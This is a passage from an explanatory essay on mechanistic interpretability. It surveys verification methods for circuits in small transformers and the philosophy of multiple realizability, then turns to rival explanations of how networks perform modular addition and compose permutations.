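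Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something else, that a circuit doesn't depend on the exact examples used to find it. They delete examples at random many times, search for a circuit each time, and keep the components that almost always appear. Suppose each example has a 90% chance of deletion and a component appears in more than 95% of the searches. If someone changes five examples, the chance that all five are deleted is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and in those cases the change makes no difference. The component's share can therefore fall by at most 0.41, which keeps it above one half. (It could still drop below the 95% needed for a certificate, which the theorem as printed seems to rule out.)

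The method works on GPT-2 Small, where the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections at equal or better accuracy. But the method guarantees only that the result is stable, not that it is faithful, so a search that always returned the same wrong circuit would still pass.

### How far the guarantees scale

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and verified circuits both still work only on small models. Researchers have reached larger models by proving narrower claims.

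In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit with three connections in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. On 1,280 fixed prompts, it always agrees with a short program, every connection is necessary, and small changes to the final state never alter the choice. The checks took 67 seconds. But Somani first rebuilt the model, removing its normalisation layers and replacing the relevant attention heads with short programs, because circuits found in the trained model were only nearly exact. For a similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. The result shows that someone can build a model of this size with a verifiable part, but it does not verify a description of a model as trained.

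In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) bounded where the attention heads of an unmodified GPT-2 can attend when the numbers representing the input words change slightly. Earlier work had assigned two first-layer heads the same role, detecting repeated names. For changes of up to 0.0005, the researchers proved that one head's main target stays the same on all 60 test prompts. They could prove this for the other head on only one prompt, though that head had attended as expected on only 36 of the unaltered prompts.

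These regions are too small for the certificates to cover any other sentence. By the paper's calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. Beyond the first layer, the method relies on a sampled estimate of one error term, enlarged by a safety factor, so those results are not full proofs. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

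In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders on GPT-2 and on models with one to two billion parameters, the largest so far. For each layer, they take the states that a sentence produces under many word substitutions, fill in the region between them, and bound the largest error of any coordinate in that region. They get the lower bound from an attack that searches for large errors and the upper bound from a verifier.

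In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers, so a conservative verifier doesn't fully explain the growth. Training a sparse autoencoder to account for the verifier's bound cut its certified error by about 90% in layer 6. Even so, of the 20 most active features on the original sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 under every substitution. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changes in 21% of single-synonym substitutions.

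Each of these guarantees covers a single layer, and combining them requires each layer's verified region to contain every state the previous layer can produce. In the layer 6 example, the region is about five times too small. Enlarging it worsens the error bound and widens the range of outputs that the next layer's region must contain, so combining the guarantees presents the same difficulty as in the 10.23 example.

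### Heuristic estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical-case estimate. They point to a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on the "presumption of independence", which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they aren't, and then revising the estimate.

The worst-case bound can be far larger than the typical error. Suppose each of the ten stages acts on 1,000 coordinates, doubles deviations along a single direction and leaves the rest alone. The worst-case bound is still 10.23. But an error in a random direction has only a small component along the doubled direction, and ten errors in unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so they add up to about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.032$.

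We can also estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in a sample. The equality network fails when one difference is 200 and the other is 1. If we know this from its weights and treat the two differences as independent, we get a failure rate of $2/201^2$, or about 1 in 20,000, without running the network.

But suppose the two differences always add up to 201, except when both are 0. Each still takes every value from 0 to 200 equally often, yet the network now fails on 2 of every 201 inputs, about 200 times the estimate. Training adjusts all of a network's parts together, so their errors may well be related in ways nobody has noticed. A heuristic estimate has no confidence level to account for this risk, so it should be checked against failures common enough to measure before anyone relies on it for rare ones.

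## Checking whether rival descriptions pass as well

A description can pass all the tests so far and still have a rival that passes them too. A single network can satisfy many algorithms, which is a problem for anyone who claims to have found the one it uses. People often confuse this with the fact that many different mechanisms can carry out one algorithm, which is why a short description of a large network is possible.

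### One algorithm, many mechanisms

Philosophers call a high-level state or process multiply realizable when different low-level mechanisms can carry it out. Hilary Putnam used this idea in 1967 to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were one physical state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that state whenever they were in pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely, and proposed that a state is pain because of its causes and its effects on behaviour and other mental states.

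Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to every science other than physics. Economists have laws about monetary exchange, but people can pay with coins, banknotes or strings of shells. A physical description that covered all of these would be an enormous list of alternatives, and no law of physics is about such a list.

Jaegwon Kim objected in 1992 that this argument undermines the high-level sciences it was supposed to protect. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we learn nothing about nephrite from a thousand samples of jadeite. If the mechanisms of pain are as varied as Putnam and Fodor say, we should learn just as little about octopus pain by studying human pain, and psychology splits into separate sciences of human pain, octopus pain and so on. Fodor replied in 1997 that we have to investigate whether a regularity holds across different mechanisms, and that many do.

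Other critics doubted the examples. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had described mental states coarsely enough for a person and an octopus to share one, but brain states so finely that hardly any two match. Neuroscientists, by contrast, regularly identify the same brain area in different species. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro add that a physical difference should count as multiple realization only if it changes how the thing does its job. Corkscrews with and without levers differ in this way, but steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design do not. Polger and Shapiro think multiple realization is much rarer than Putnam and Fodor supposed. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett defend the examples. People whose eyes contain slightly different light-sensitive pigments can all have normal colour vision, and the scientists who study these pigments classify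 them as different.

The debate is easier to settle for networks, because both models are written out. The alignment has to state which low-level values count as the same, so nobody can change the grain of description partway through the argument. We can also give Kim's worry a definite answer. If we slightly change the output weight of the hand-built equality network, anything that follows from the circuit still holds. For example, changing one stored answer still reverses the output. The rare mistakes on large differences don't carry over, because they depend on the weight.

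### When a low-level difference can be ignored

Merging values expresses multiple realizability inside a single network, as when the equality network's alignment maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to "different".

James Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance says when this is legitimate. A low-level difference is irrelevant to an effect, conditional on a high-level variable, if changing the low-level details while the high-level variable keeps its value never changes the effect. Let $\pi$ map the states of the aligned part $N$ to high-level values, and $\pi_Y$ map the network's outputs to high-level answers. Then for any two states $n$ and $n'$,

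$$\pi(n) = \pi(n') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_Y\big(\mathcal{L}_{N=n}(b)\big) = \pi_Y\big(\mathcal{L}_{N=n'}(b)\big)$$

for every base input $b$ in the claimed scope, and also when we intervene on the other high-level variables at the same time. The condition matters, because $h_1$ is certainly relevant by itself: raising it from 0 to 1 can reverse the answer. But once we know that the first pair differs, it makes no difference which of the two units is on.

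Yablo's pigeon, which pecks at any shade of red, satisfies the same condition. If the bird pecked harder at scarlet, we could still merge the shades to explain whether it pecks, but not how hard. Similarly, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would need separate values if the equality network had a second output showing which item was larger.

With inputs up to 200, the size of a difference matters slightly. The states (1, 0) and (200, 0) both count as "different", but they lead to different answers when the other pair differs by 1, so merging them is an approximation.

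The formal condition doesn't draw Polger and Shapiro's distinction. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) work in the same way, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, but two networks could carry out an algorithm using quite different arithmetic. Causal abstraction lets us ignore either kind of difference if it doesn't affect the result.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known case of different arithmetic is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, so that 5 + 9 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two mechanisms for it, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) summarises both. Both mechanisms begin by placing the numbers at equal distances around a circle.

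The Clock adds the angles. On a 12-hour face, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, where 2 is. The Pizza averages the two points instead. The point midway between 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which wraps around to 2.

Averaging has a weakness, because the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart. For numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle with $p$ positions and radius 1, its distance from the centre is

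$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{p}\right|.$$

On the 12-hour face, the positions of 4 and 10 average to the exact centre, and so do those of 1 and 7, although the first pair sums to 2 (mod 12) and the second to 8. A network that averages therefore needs several circles with different spacings. When $p$ is a prime such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

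The Clock and Pizza mechanisms can both give the right answer on every input. In a Clock, all input pairs with the same sum produce the same internal state, so copying the state from one such pair to another changes nothing. Doing the same in a Pizza changes how strongly the network favours the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in networks whose attention was fixed and uniform, and the Clock in networks that learned where to attend. Some networks contained both. The task and the data were the same, so we can't infer a network's mechanism from what it was trained to do.

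McCracken and colleagues argue that both mechanisms carry out one more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that we can recover a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number is 10, the only one in both the list 3, 10, 17, … and the list 10, 23, 36, …

A prime has no factors to use this way, but a network can approximate the method. Consider a neuron whose response rises and falls 11 times as the input runs through 66 numbers. It responds identically to numbers that are 6 apart, so it detects the set of numbers that share a remainder after division by 6. With 67 numbers, its responses to numbers 6 apart are almost identical, so it detects a rough version of that set. Neurons with other frequencies detect other rough sets, and the answer is the number that fits all of them. The paper's theorem assumes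 that each neuron's response rises and falls regularly. Under that assumption, with 59 numbers, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the size of the input range, as predicted.

The account is more general because it covers transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers, but it doesn't make the Clock and the Pizza the same mechanism. To predict how a network's confidence falls for nearly opposite numbers, we still have to know which of the two it uses.

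### One network, thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many descriptions of a single network pass the usual tests. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed "exclusive or", which is True when exactly one of two inputs is True.

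Méloux and colleagues ran two searches. The first started with circuits. They kept every subnetwork that still did the task perfectly without the rest of the network, then listed the ways to label each one's neurons with logic gates that fitted their activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, or 45,543 in all. The second search started with two algorithms and looked for neurons where every interchange intervention had the predicted result (an IIA of 1). Both algorithms passed, with 159 placements in total.

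For another network of the same size, four of the 56 formulas for "exclusive or" up to a certain length passed. Wider networks allowed far more descriptions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several descriptions.

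The four formulas that passed describe only two different algorithms. Two of them, "at least one, and not both" and "neither both nor none", use the same neurons and differ only in which value of each neuron counts as True, so they predict the same result for every swap. The other two are related in the same way.

Other rivals do disagree, but only about states that ordinary inputs never produce. In one circuit, two neurons $u$ and $v$ feed the output. One labelling makes the output "not $u$", and another makes it "$v$ and not $u$":

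| True inputs | $u$ | $v$ | "not $u$" | "$v$ and not $u$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (never occurs) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can create the state in the last row by copying $u$ from an input with one True value and $v$ from an input with two. The labellings predict opposite answers for that state, so this double swap would rule out at least one of them. The search checked the labels only against activations on ordinary inputs, which is much weaker evidence.

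Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. We could stop asking for a unique explanation and judge each explanation by whether it helps us predict or control the network. We could prefer the simplest, although in their experiments this didn't narrow the candidates to one. We could require a description to account for the parts it omits, as a full causal abstraction should, or to pass several independent kinds of test. Or we could accept that we may never have evidence that favors one description over another, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different quantities but predict the same experimental results.

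Accounting for the omitted parts seems the most promising of these. In the network with four successful formulas, a description could place "at least one" at either of two neurons in the first layer. If each description also claims that the other neuron is irrelevant, both claims are false, because changing either neuron alone can change the output. The comparison with mechanics is less helpful because physicists can translate one version of mechanics into the other. This makes the versions more like the two formulas with True and False exchanged than like rival accounts of a network.

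### Compatible or in conflict

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Under a stricter test, two descriptions are incompatible only if they predict different results for some intervention on the network. To apply this test, we choose a change to activations that both descriptions cover, translate it into each high-level model, and compare the predicted outputs.

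Two descriptions are compatible when one is a coarser version of the other. If an algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and a simpler algorithm is an exact abstraction of that algorithm, then the simpler one is also an exact abstraction of the network. For example, we can drop the second stored answer from the equality circuit and compute the output from the first stored answer and the last two items. The result is less detailed than the full circuit but consistent with it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example from machine learning. A program can be described as stochastic gradient descent, as the variant Adam, or as Adam with a certain learning rate, and all three descriptions are true.

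The two programs for adding three numbers conflict if we place $x+y$ and $y+z$ at the same location, because they predict different results for some swaps there. The equality circuit and the more accurate ratio rule also conflict in rare cases, so they can't both be exactly true, though each has its uses.

Two descriptions that get a perfect score on the same complete set of swaps can't disagree about any of them, because the network produces one output for each swap. They can conflict only outside the set, perhaps on double swaps or on changes to neurons that one of them ignores. When the scores are imperfect, only the swaps on which the descriptions disagree help to choose between them. If two descriptions agree on 90% of swaps, a difference of a few points in overall IIA can come from a large difference on the other 10%.

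(An unrestricted translation would defeat this comparison as well, since it can make almost any algorithm pass.)

### The dispute over permutation networks

One dispute shows how hard it can be to find an intervention that distinguishes two rival descriptions. It concerned a network that receives two rearrangements of five items and has to output the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Five items have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call such a system of operations a group, and addition on a clock is another example.

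Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks with one hidden layer solve this by multiplying matrices. One can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement $a$ so that combining rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate $c$ the score

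$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the main network's output scores. The network's input weights used only 17 of 120 possible directions, exactly the ones the two sets require. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched the larger product matrix raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Across 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting points, the networks learned different sets of matrices and different numbers of them.

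Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case in which each matrix is 1 or −1. Instead, the rearrangements could be grouped into sets, called cosets, and nearly every neuron gave a constant response within each of these sets. A typical set contains all the rearrangements that move a given item to a given position. On this account, each neuron rules out one such move, and the 25 combinations of item and position together identify the answer. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged.

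The output scores couldn't distinguish the two accounts. For the most commonly learned matrices, the trace is the number of items that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. The matrix score for $c$ therefore counts the items that $c$ and the right answer move to the same position. The coset account gives $c$ a point for every set that contains both $c$ and the right answer, which is the same count.

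Stander and colleagues also ran interventions, and all of them came out as the coset account predicts. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has no cosets of the required kind, so those networks can't use the coset algorithm. The table shows the accuracy after each change:

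| Change to the network | Rearranging five items | Adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

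Each intervention has an effect in the same direction on networks that use the coset mechanism and on networks that use a different one. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

Wu and colleagues then worked out how the neurons combine. Suppose the network has to do $y$ first and then $x$. For the common matrices, it assigns a number $v_k$ to each position $k$, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron for item $i$ and position $j$ compares two of these numbers, one for the position where $y$ puts the item and one for the position from which $x$ would move it to $j$. If the positions are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays off. Added up over all the neurons, the score of a candidate $z$ comes to

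$$\text{constant} - \sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{x^{-1}(z(i))} - v_{y(i)}\big),$$

where $z(i)$ is the position where $z$ puts item $i$, and $x^{-1}$ undoes $x$. For the right answer, every term is 0. For a wrong answer, the five differences still add up to 0 but aren't all 0, so at least one is positive and lowers the score.

In this circuit, each neuron uses a single set of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues found both properties in every network they examined. Chughtai and colleagues had also been puzzled to find that networks strongly prefer one of two sets of matrices of equal size. Wu and colleagues' account explains that networks have this preference because the preferred set needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

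It can also predict different scores for two wrong candidates that each misplace two items, whereas a plain count of matching items would score them the same. With the numbers above, a candidate that swaps the positions valued 4 and 2 loses 2 points, while one that swaps those valued 4 and −4 loses 8. These differences may explain part of the 15% of the variation that the matrix account did not, although a network with several such circuits could even them out.

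Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks. The coset account never gave a bound above zero, and they could get no useful bound from the matrix account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. They concede that a failed proof isn't strong evidence against an account, because the proof may have underestimated the accuracy more than it had to.

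They claim to understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, the position numbers vary from neuron to neuron or some combinations of item and position are missing, so the argument that the right answer always wins fails. These networks also pass the tests that supported the two earlier accounts, and only a failed proof revealed that they work differently.
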